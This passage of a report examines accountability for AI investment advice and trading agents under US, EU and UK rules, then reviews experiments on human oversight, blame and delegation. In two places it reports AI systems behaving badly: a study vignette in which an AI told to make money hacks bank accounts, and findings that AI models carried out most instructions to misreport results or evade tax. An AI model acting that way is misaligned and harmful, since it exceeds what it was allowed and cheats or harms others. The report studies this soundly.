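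The 2023 proposal would have answered few of these questions. It addressed technology that a firm uses, so it would probably have applied to Robinhood's in-app agent but not to one the nurse brought from elsewhere. It also dealt with conflicts of interest, but an agent with no conflict can still misread a company's accounts.

The case for leaving the rules alone is reasonable. People are free to trade on bad tips, and the law does not make a broker pay when a customer follows a relative's advice. A separate account limits how much most customers can lose. FINRA's rules already apply to any technology a firm uses, and its warnings about AI agents show that it is paying attention. On this view, existing rules already bind a broker that makes recommendations through its own agent, and regulators only have to enforce those rules.

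That argument is persuasive for in-app agents but less so for outside agents, which, unlike a brother-in-law giving advice, are sold to millions of people and read their account balances before advising them. If neither the broker nor the developer owes the customer a duty of care, enforcing existing duties more strictly won't help her.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. As of early December, the SEC does not appear to have published a reply or any guidance on when a trading agent makes a recommendation. Morrison Foerster reports that Peirce's resignation took effect on 2 October, leaving Atkins and Uyeda, both Republicans, as the only commissioners. Uyeda voted against the 2023 proposal, so its revival looks unlikely for now.

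The SEC could still answer the two central questions without a new rule by publishing an interpretation of its existing rules. For in-app agents, it could apply the 2001 examples to a chatbot. For outside agents, it would have to decide whether a company is in the advice business when its product gives personal investment advice but most of its customers never ask for any.

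## Named managers in Britain and automated advice in the European Union

In the United States, a brokerage firm's responsibility for an AI agent's trades depends largely on whether the firm made a recommendation. European Union law also applies only to firms that advise clients or manage their money, but it states explicitly that using software does not reduce their responsibility. Britain copied that rule when it left the EU. Britain also requires financial firms to name their senior managers and write down what each one is responsible for.

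### The EU rule on automated advice

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a firm that advises a client or manages her portfolio to assess whether its choices suit her. Under Article 54(1) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, which sets out the detailed rules, a firm that provides these services "in whole or in part through an automated or semi-automated system" is responsible for the assessment, and that responsibility "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". Better Regulation's *Assessment of suitability and suitability reports* reproduces the text.

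The words "in part" and "semi-automated" extend the article to cases where a person presents the system's advice. If an adviser at a bank in Lyon types a client's details into a vendor's program and recommends the fund it returns, the bank cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the vendor made the assessment. The section of the regulation that contains the article, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, also forbids firms to create "any ambiguity or confusion about their responsibilities". The bank would probably break that rule too if it told the client that the program's choices were the adviser's alone.

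The article does not help a client who brings her own AI agent. If she connects a general-purpose chatbot to her brokerage account, the broker may only be carrying out her orders, in which case it has no suitability assessment to be responsible for. The article also does not settle who compensates her for bad advice. In *Genil 48 v Bankinter* (2013), a case under the previous version of MiFID, the EU's Court of Justice left the contractual consequences of a missing assessment to each member state's law.

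EU law is stricter than US law about explaining advice. Before a retail client trades on a firm's advice, the firm must normally give her a written statement of how the advice fits her aims and circumstances. Regulation Best Interest has no such requirement. Even if a language model wrote the statement, the client could show it to another adviser or a court.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, applied the suitability rules to algorithms in guidelines it revised in 2023. Under these guidelines, firms should test an algorithm, record changes to it and monitor the advice it produces. They should deal with any error they find that is likely to make the advice unsuitable, suspending the service if necessary. Barr Rosenberg's instruction to wait for the next version of the model before fixing the error would have been hard to defend under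 the guidelines.

ESMA also expects the staff who help define automated tools to understand the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms, and to be able to review the advice. But an adviser who only presents the results may not count as one of these staff, so the person the client meets could still know very little about the tool. US rules leave it unclear whether anyone at a brokerage firm must understand the tool itself.

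In May 2024 ESMA issued its first guidance specifically on AI for firms serving retail investors, *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It covers both tools the firm has adopted and chatbots that staff use without their managers' knowledge. The risks it lists include over-reliance on AI by both firms and clients, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA issues initial guidance for firms using AI in investment services* (2024). FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services* reports that a firm's management body remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them.

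The EU's AI Act, which entered into force two months later, adds little on this point. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not investment advice.

### How Britain makes a manager answerable

ESMA's statement places responsibility on a group of directors, while Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns it to individuals. The regime has covered banks since March 2016 and most other financial firms, including investment advisers, since December 2019. The FCA enforces it alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers.

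A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job. The firm must submit a *statement of responsibilities* setting out what that person will manage. This prevents a problem common in the American cases, where the SEC often punished a firm without publicly establishing which executive was responsible.

Suppose a British advice firm licenses an AI tool, and its operations director's statement makes her responsible for technology. The tool recommends hard-to-sell funds to 60 retired clients who need ready cash. To punish her under what British law calls the duty of responsibility, the FCA must prove that:

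- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- she was responsible for managing the activity in which it happened
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The FCA has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. A 2013 Act would have made senior managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament moved the burden to the regulators in 2016. The FCA does not have to prove that the manager knew about the fault, so not knowing about it is no defence if a reasonable manager would have found out.

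The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a second route, to show that the manager personally broke one of the regulators' conduct rules. Under one of these rules, a senior manager may delegate a responsibility only to "an appropriate person" and must oversee how that person carries it out. The operations director could put a head of data in charge of the tool, but she could hardly claim to have delegated the job to the tool itself, because software is not a person.

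No senior management role exists specifically for AI. At a large firm, the head of operations would usually be accountable for the technology and the head of risk for the controls on it. Most small advice firms have neither role, so the responsibility would probably fall to a director who also runs the rest of the business.

A firm must certify at least once a year that each adviser who meets clients is fit to do the job, which includes being competent. The adviser does not need a regulator's approval. Retail investment advisers also need a recognised qualification and an annual statement of professional standing from an accredited body. The yearly assessment could cover whether the adviser understands the firm's AI tool, although the rules don't say so explicitly. The certification rules may change, since the Treasury proposed in July 2025 to remove them from statute and let the regulators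 design a more flexible system.

At firms that trade by algorithm, certification already covers the people who approve a trading algorithm for use or monitor whether it still complies with the rules. A similar role for advice software would fill the gap in FINRA's supervision rule, which requires a supervisor for every broker but not for the software.

### What the Consumer Duty adds

Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Mills (2026) writes in *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA's board on AI in retail finance, that products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and that firms must communicate so that customers can make informed decisions.

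The Duty also requires firms to monitor customers' results after the sale and check whether some groups do worse than others. A firm that knew only its tool's overall error rate would therefore be expected to examine results for retired clients separately. A conduct rule applies the same standard to individuals, so the adviser and the operations director must each act to deliver good outcomes within their own jobs.

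British law lets private individuals sue for losses caused by a breach of the FCA's suitability rules, though not for a breach of the Consumer Duty. American clients have no such right to sue under Regulation Best Interest. Most British clients would find it easier to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to use and can order a firm to pay more than £400,000. Its decision binds the firm if the client accepts it. If the firm has collapsed, an industry-funded compensation scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice.

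In Britain, naming a manager mainly affects who has to explain and who may be punished. The firm or the compensation scheme pays the client, so compensation doesn't depend on the manager's own money.

### The manager who trusted his supplier's letter

No British regulator seems to have punished a senior manager over an AI model. The closest case involves Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers.

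TSB had been using its former owner's computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology companies, known as SABIS, would design, build and run. Abarca had led SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB. According to the PRA's final notice, his statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration, and he was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

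TSB made the main move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

Abarca had relied heavily on a letter that SABIS sent on 5 April. SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It also reported that three of its four most important suppliers had confirmed they were prepared. The fourth replied on 10 April. All but one of these confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests.

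On 17 April Abarca told the board that SABIS was prepared and wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He covered SABIS's readiness in one paragraph. The board's papers did not include the letter.

The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly. After some services moved to the new platform early and ran into trouble, he did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's abilities. He did not get enough evidence that SABIS and its suppliers had finished their preparations, or ask for an updated letter before the migration. He also did not check whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations. The supplier contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules, but the PRA held that relying on this was not enough.

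In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620. It started from £116,600, which was 15% of his yearly income of £777,357, and took off 30% because he settled. The fine equalled about 38 days' pay. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

TSB paid about a thousand times Abarca's fine in fines and redress. The PRA and FCA had fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The regulators did not fine SABIS.

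### What the case means for a vendor's AI model

The advice firm's operations director is in a similar position to Abarca. Her AI vendor is like SABIS, and the developer of the underlying model is like one of SABIS's suppliers, because she may have no direct contact with that developer.

Suppose in a trial the tool recommends hard-to-sell funds to six of 50 retired clients who need ready cash. The vendor writes that it has addressed the problem and expects its next tests to confirm this. That letter has the same weakness as the one from SABIS, which the PRA described as partly a statement "of good intention or expectations". The manager should get the test results, have her own staff rerun the 50 cases, and ask whether the vendor has independently checked the developer's claims. If any tests are unfinished when the board decides whether to launch, she should tell the board which ones.

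She could do all of this without understanding how the model works internally, just as the PRA did not expect Abarca to inspect SABIS's code. The PRA faulted him for passing on a supplier's assurance as if he had tested it. American courts and the SEC have found a similar fault in brokers who relay someone else's recommendation.

The PRA also wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities". If a vendor refuses to provide evidence about its tool, the reasonable step may be not to use it. A small advice firm has little power to demand test results from a large AI company, so it could be unable to use some of the best models unless an independent body tests them for everyone.

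Abarca's case is only a rough guide. He settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The case rested on outsourcing rules for banks, which might not cover an advice firm that buys a software licence, although its managers would still have to take reasonable steps. A migration also has a deadline for being ready, whereas a vendor may change an AI model every few weeks, so one thorough review before launch would soon be out of date.

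The PRA criticised Abarca for his own conduct, including the assurance he gave the board. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that it also remains to be seen whether a senior manager would be held accountable for the failings of people below her. That question would arise if, for example, a head of data misreported the trial.

### The British debate of 2026

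Managers have had few firm answers about how much checking is enough. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 legal experts were urging the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failures.

That month MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait and see" approach to AI. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), they asked the FCA to publish, by the end of the year, practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers need when AI could cause harm.

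The MPs also wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026 as *critical third parties*, whose services to the financial sector regulators can oversee directly. The Treasury replied that it expected to make its first decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Designation would put some suppliers under direct supervision for the first time. But it is meant to protect the financial system from failures such as a widespread outage, and it would not make an AI developer answer for one client's unsuitable portfolio.

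In replies in April 2026, all three authorities rejected the charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach and argued that existing rules already apply to AI, according to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The FCA pointed to a 2024 paper on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers rules apply. FOW (2026) reports that in June the FCA repeated that it would not introduce new AI regulations and promised examples of good and poor practice instead.

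Sheldon Mills published his review in July. He found broad support for keeping the current framework, and no firm argued that the accountability model for senior managers should change. He ranked uses of AI by how much the human still does, and judged where each set of rules would come under strain:

| Human's role | What the AI does | Senior managers rules | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Work well | Works well |
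| Collaborator | Works alongside the human | Work well | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends; the human decides | Work well, but the human may need to challenge the output | Works well, with questions about suitability and fair value |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the human to authorise | Harder to apply | Harder to apply |
| Observer | Acts within set limits while the human monitors | Under pressure | Under pressure |

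An adviser who relays an AI tool's recommendation belongs in the "consultant" row, where Mills is fairly confident. That confidence depends on the adviser actually making the decision. If she accepts every recommendation within 15 seconds, the firm's records will list her as a consultant although she is barely an approver, so the strain may appear earlier than the table suggests.

In the "observer" row, Mills expects accountability to remain clear but become harder to exercise. Everyone would know which manager was responsible, but she might struggle to show that she had meaningful control. He recommended that the FCA clarify what "reasonable steps" means for more autonomous systems and set expectations for testing them after launch as well as before.

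Mills also found the gap that exposes Robinhood's customers. British financial regulation applies to particular activities, and a general-purpose chatbot may influence someone's investments without clearly carrying out any of them. A named manager is no help to people whose advice did not come from a regulated firm. About 26% of people in the review's survey trusted such tools for financial advice, and many did not realise they might have no formal way to get compensation. Mills proposed that the FCA review the issue within three to six months.

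In October the FCA published its promised examples in *AI in financial services* (2026). They are meant to help firms apply the existing rules, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects, Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports.

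On 24 November the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. That confirms who is responsible, which few people had disputed, but the MPs and lawyers mainly wanted to know what a responsible manager has to do.

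### Scapegoats and cautious managers

One objection to naming a manager is that the manager may become a scapegoat. TSB's executives and board relied on Abarca's word that SABIS was ready, yet the PRA does not seem to have fined any other individual over the migration. TSB had also announced a new target date almost a month before it finished its revised plan, so others had helped create the pressure Abarca was under. With an AI model, the named manager could be two companies away from the engineers who caused the fault. If she had no way to find it, she would be a moral crumple zone despite her seniority.

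But Abarca had much more control than the pilots and plant operators in Elish's examples. He had almost two weeks after the letter arrived, a department to help him and enough influence to delay the project, as he had done in 2017. The PRA punished him for relying too readily on the supplier, which he could have avoided, rather than for the technical faults themselves. The reasonable-steps test should also protect a manager whose careful checks failed to find a fault.

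That protection depends on the regulator's judgement of what was possible at the time. If the chief executive gave the operations director three days and no budget to test the tool, the FCA should examine the chief executive's conduct too. The operations director would be wise to put her request for more time in writing.

The other objection is that managers will avoid useful tools. Suppose an AI tool would save 10,000 clients £50 a year each, or £500,000 in total. The operations director may get none of that money. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the tool will fail and cost her £200,000 in fines and lost pay, her expected loss from approving it is £4,000. She may turn it down even though clients would be better off. Only about 9% of consumers in Britain use traditional financial advice, so excessive caution could leave many people without help.

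The evidence for such caution is mixed. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of financial firms said they were using AI, so personal accountability had not stopped them from adopting it. But only 2% of their uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Firms might have avoided autonomous systems because of the rules, or because the technology was not yet good enough. Respondents to the Mills Review did suggest that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would give firms more confidence to adopt such systems.

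The regime is also meant to make managers somewhat cautious. Mills argues that personal accountability could discourage firms from treating regulatory penalties as a cost of rapid growth. In the same 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. If a manager at one of those firms delays a launch until she has seen the test results, she is taking the care that the PRA faulted Abarca for not taking.

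## Experiments on human checking and on who gets blamed

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union hold people and firms responsible for automated advice partly so that someone will check it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from earlier research that people were unable to do what the policies expected of them. Even so, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, wrote in May that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

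Green's review covers governments and older software, so newer experiments with bankers are a better guide to what brokers might do.

### Do professionals catch the software's mistakes?

The experiment closest to a broker's job took place at a German savings bank in September 2021. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 experienced bankers whether the bank's customers should invest in certain personal loans. The researchers had trained an AI model on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans outside its training data. Each banker judged ten loans alone, then judged them again after seeing the model's risk ratings. The researchers picked one recommendation from each round and paid the banker €10 for each of the two that was correct.

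The bankers' final recommendations matched the model's in only 70% of cases, so they were not simply copying it. But their changes did not improve the advice, which was about three percentage points less accurate than the model's, a gap small enough to be chance. For ten of the loans, the researchers compared the model's recommendation with the bankers' most common one. Each was right on seven loans, and they disagreed on two, so the bankers had corrected one of the model's mistakes and added one of their own.

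Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did not do much better. They overrode an AI system's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. If the experiment's four groups were of similar size, the AI was right about 75% of the time, and people rejected roughly 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its wrong advice. They were only slightly able to tell correct advice from wrong advice. Giving them explanations and a breakdown of the advice raised the share of good decisions from 61.8% to 66.9% because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting its errors.

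A brokerage firm that measured only how often its brokers rejected a tool's advice could therefore mistake rejecting good advice for careful checking. It would also need to know whether the rejected advice was wrong.

In the largest of these experiments, which concerned discrimination, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany either fair or biased AI advice on whom to hire or lend to. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, the professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. An earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024), reported that they largely ignored the AI's advice. These findings could both be true, because someone who pays little attention to advice will not notice that it is biased.

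Financial advisers have biases of their own. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared professional advisers' recommendations with those of language models and found that advisers strongly tended to recommend portfolios like their own to clients, though older and more experienced advisers did so less. An adviser who overrules an AI tool may be replacing its error with a personal preference.

People may also be less swayed by AI advice if they judge the case themselves first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 experiment with trainee teachers, participants who did this were less likely to accept bad AI advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a similar result from criminal justice. People predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction,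 and only a minority changed their answers. They also knew that the program was right just 68% of the time, which may have made them more sceptical.

The German bankers also judged each loan before seeing the model's rating, so they may have been more independent than a broker who reads a tool's answer first. A firm could copy this arrangement cheaply by hiding the tool's output until the broker has entered his own view, although he might then ignore good advice as well as bad.

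The bank experiment shows that experience in finance doesn't guarantee better advice than a model's. It does not show how often a broker would approve a plainly unsuitable fund. The bankers spent about ten minutes on the task, earned no commission on what they recommended, and had €10 at stake rather than their licences. They also had the same facts as the model. A broker may know that his client is about to buy a house or is caring for a sick husband, so he could add more to a judgement of suitability than to a prediction of default.

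### Does having to answer make people check?

An experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 suggests that accountability can make people check an automated aid more carefully. Participants flew a simulated aircraft with the help of an aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, overlooked fewer problems and followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions.

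But software may weaken the sense of responsibility that makes this work. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of hiring, distinguishes responsibility for doing a task from accountability, the obligation to justify the result. People who share a task with colleagues often feel less responsible for it, and the same can happen with a machine. A broker might know that he must answer for a recommendation and still feel that the tool has done the checking.

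Accountability could also make people judge software too harshly. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, reasoned that people under scrutiny analyse information more critically and so pay more attention to an adviser's imperfections. They designed an experiment to test whether, under scrutiny, a high but imperfect accuracy rate increases reliance on an algorithm less than on a human adviser. If so, a broker who fears a disciplinary hearing might reject a tool that performs better than he does.

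What people have to answer for also matters. Regulators mostly examine the process, asking whether a broker had a reasonable basis for his advice or a manager took reasonable steps, while clients care more about the outcome. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, Sluga asks whether scrutiny of the process or of the outcome produces more accurate judgements, and whether the answer depends on the task.

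Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. People who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge that helped others.

Investment advice is harder to judge by outcome than the forecasts were. The forecasters soon found out whether they were right, but a bad recommendation may take years to lose money, and luck can hide it. If the 68-year-old's private credit fund did well by luck, a firm that judged only results would reward a broker who had never read about the fund's withdrawal limits. A firm could both review individual recommendations when brokers make them and track results across hundreds of clients.

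None of these experiments told professionals that they would be punished for an AI tool's mistakes. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, comes closer by varying how accountable participants are for the AI's errors when they forecast demand for products. It began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027. Its participants have much less at stake than someone risking a career, so the results will be only weak evidence about the effect of a FINRA suspension.

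### Who gets the blame?

Elish based the idea of the moral crumple zone on accidents that she had selected, but researchers have since tested it with invented ones. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; journal version 2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants fatal crashes of cars with two drivers, a main driver and a second who could intervene. In some crashes, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it. If one driver was a human and the other a machine, participants consistently blamed the machine less. If both were humans or both were machines, participants blamed them about equally.

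A broker who passes on a tool's bad recommendation is rather like a driver who fails to take over from a partially automated car, though the broker usually has more time to act. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame drivers even when the drivers had no real chance to react and could not reasonably have avoided the crash.

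People can blame a machine more than a human when the two are not working together. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), participants blamed automated cars more than cars that people drove, however difficult the situation was. People evidently blame machines, but they may blame them less when a human shares the controls.

People can put most of the blame on an AI agent even when a human gave the order. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure. They also thought it was better able to foresee the outcome, rating it 67.9 on average against 38.1 for the user. The public might be similarly lenient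 towards a Robinhood customer who gave her agent such a vague goal, but the company's terms still make her responsible.

Advice differs from delegation because the person who receives it still makes the decision. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had people make selfish or generous choices with real money after reading advice from an AI, from a person or from neither. Evaluators could then spend their own money to punish them. Evaluators were more lenient towards selfish people who had followed selfish advice, and harsher towards those who had ignored advice to be generous. They considered people who followed selfish AI advice more responsible than people who followed selfish human advice, but did not punish them more.

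If evaluators treated brokers in the same way, "the tool recommended it" would excuse a broker about as well as "my colleague recommended it". Brokers would also have a reason to do what the tool says, because they can share the blame if they follow bad advice, but look worse for rejecting good advice than if they had never asked for it.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) examines academic advising, which is closer to the broker's office because it involves a human adviser, an AI assistant and a person who depends on both. Responsibility seemed to stay with the human adviser, but the researchers inferred this from ratings of trust and did not ask about responsibility directly. The AI was also always right when it corrected the adviser, so the study can't show what happens when the adviser relays an AI's mistake.

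### When the blame moves to the victim

Part of the blame may even fall on the person who was harmed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a harmful weight-loss plan and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

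Between 27% and 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI moved some of that blame to the victim or the user rather than to the company, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure.

Suppose jurors find that a client lost $46,000 and first assign 10% of the fault to her, 70% to the broker and his firm, and 20% to the AI. If the AI's 20% all goes to the broker and the firm, she can recover 90% of her loss, or $41,400. If half of it goes to her, she can recover only $36,800. A few US states deny compensation to anyone even slightly at fault. In those states, moving 1% of the fault to a client who had none would cost her the whole $46,000.

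Nguyen and colleagues also taught some participants rules like this one and showed them the financial effect of each division of fault, but this rarely changed their answers. The researchers therefore suggest a narrow change in the law that would let a victim collect her whole award from any party that had carelessly deployed or used generative AI.

Experiments on blame measure what members of the public think after reading a short scenario, whereas regulators apply written rules and arbitrators usually decide customers' claims against brokers. The mock jurors had legal instructions, which makes their answers more relevant to a claim for damages, but none of their cases involved a professional adviser. People might blame brokers more than they blame drivers or chatbot users, because clients pay brokers for their judgement and the law requires brokers to understand what they recommend.

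### What people ask machines to do

AI can also change how honestly people behave before anything goes wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting every roll as a six would earn the maximum of 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to let a machine report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

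| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Chose what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of data | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

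The results were very similar in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. The researchers argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to say what the machine should do. The same could be true of a firm that sets its recommendation tool to maximise revenue, because nobody there has to tell it to sell retired clients a fund with a 5% sales charge.

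The result was different when 390 people wrote out their instructions. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for more of it than they asked humans. But across the die-rolling task and another about evading tax, AI models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of instructions to cheat fully, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money.

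A human intermediary may therefore protect clients simply by refusing dishonest instructions. This supports keeping a broker between the firm's instructions and the client, provided he can see what the firm has told the software to do. If a dishonest instruction is a setting inside the tool, he may pass on the result without knowing there was anything to refuse.

Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to stop the models from cheating. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for three of the four models. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date.

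Delegation does not always make people behave worse. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a 2025 study, people treated others about as generously whether someone had chosen to delegate a decision to a language model or the model had taken over at random. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a 2022 study of a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, delegation made people more cooperative. Both studies used cooperation games, whereas the die-rolling task let people profit privately by lying.

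A broker's temptation to earn a commission is closer to the die-rolling task, but the broker has much more than 60 cents to gain, has a job to lose, and may have known the client for years. Köbis and colleagues show that the design of an instruction can make dishonesty easier, but their figures cannot be used to estimate how many brokers would cheat.

### What a human adviser adds for the client

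Customers followed the AI's advice more when it came through a banker. In the second part of the German study, Yang and colleagues analysed the answers of 130 customers recruited in two branches of the bank. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, and they decided once before and once after receiving advice. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI.

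Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice if a banker was involved. The effect was strongest for risky loans, at about 21 points. For safer loans it was about nine points, which could have been due to chance. A third group received the banker's advice without hearing about the AI, and followed it about as often as customers who knew the AI was involved. Customers therefore seem to have responded to the banker rather than to the combination of banker and AI.

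An online version with 87 participants pointed to the same explanation. The researchers told everyone that the advice was right about 70% of the time, and people still followed it more when a banker was involved. Beliefs about accuracy did not explain this, since participants had expected bankers alone to be right less than 70% of the time. The reason seemed to be emotional trust, especially among people who were unsure of their own decisions.

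Customers in the bank benefited from this trust. The researchers estimate that those who had a banker earned about 45% more from their final investments than those with AI advice alone, mainly because they followed advice on risky loans. The bankers made the advice more persuasive but not more accurate, so customers' trust would have cost them money if the advice had been bad.

Evidence from a much larger service also suggests that human advisers affect clients more than they affect portfolios. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023) studied Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services between 2014 and 2018. An algorithm managed the money, and human advisers explained its plan and helped with matters such as tax and estate planning. The average client was 64 and had about $758,000 in the service. Vanguard assigned advisers according to who was free, so the researchers could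 compare similar clients who had different advisers.

Which adviser a client got made almost no difference to her portfolio, but it did affect whether she stayed. In ordinary markets, clients of advisers who were good at keeping people were about 23% less likely to leave than clients of less effective advisers. The difference was larger when markets fell sharply. A client who stays may avoid selling at the bottom, but the paper didn't measure what leaving cost clients. Every client in the comparison had some human help, so it can't show how many would have left without any. Greig worked for Vanguard, which benefits when clients stay.

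However, AI can influence people without a human adviser. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 400 South Korean workers with pension plans either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation for an imaginary pension balance. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the workers' portfolios. For example, if the aggressive recommendation held 40 percentage points more in shares, people who received it would end up with about 15 points more in shares than those who received the cautious one. Adding a short written reason made no detectable difference.

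The result for written reasons suggests that firms may not be able to rely on them to help clients judge advice. The bankers in Yang and colleagues' German study had no sales charge to earn, and their customers were investing money that the researchers had given them. A client with her own savings at stake might ask harder questions. But the study suggests that if she trusts her broker, his presence could make her more likely to buy a private credit fund that an AI tool has chosen, whether or not he has checked it.

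## Which features of the rules keep someone answerable, and whether they work outside finance

The bankers in the German experiment made customers more willing to follow a model's advice without making the advice more accurate. A person who presents a model's advice therefore protects clients only if they or their firm have something to lose by passing on bad advice. The financial cases differ widely in who carried each of the four burdens.

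| Case | Who owed a duty | Who explained | Who was punished | Who paid for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western's L Bonds | The firm and five brokers | The SEC, in its complaint | The firm and all five brokers | Mostly the customers |
| BlueCrest | The firm | A consultant and the press, then regulators | The firm | The firm, in part |
| Schwab | The firm | The SEC | The firm | The firm |
| Ally Invest | The firm | The firm, six years after launch | The firm | The clients |
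| AXA Rosenberg | The firm and its co-founder | The firm, two weeks after SEC examiners arrived | The firm and its co-founder | The firm |
| Wealthfront | The firm | The SEC | The firm | The clients |
| Betterment | The firm | The firm, in part, after outsiders asked | The firm | The firm, from its penalty |
| Two Sigma | The firm | The SEC | The firm; an employee faces charges | The firm |
| TSB's migration | The bank and a named manager | The regulators | The bank and the manager | The bank |
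| An outside AI agent at Robinhood | Probably nobody, for the choice of investments | Robinhood's support staff, if the customer asks | Nobody so far | The customer |

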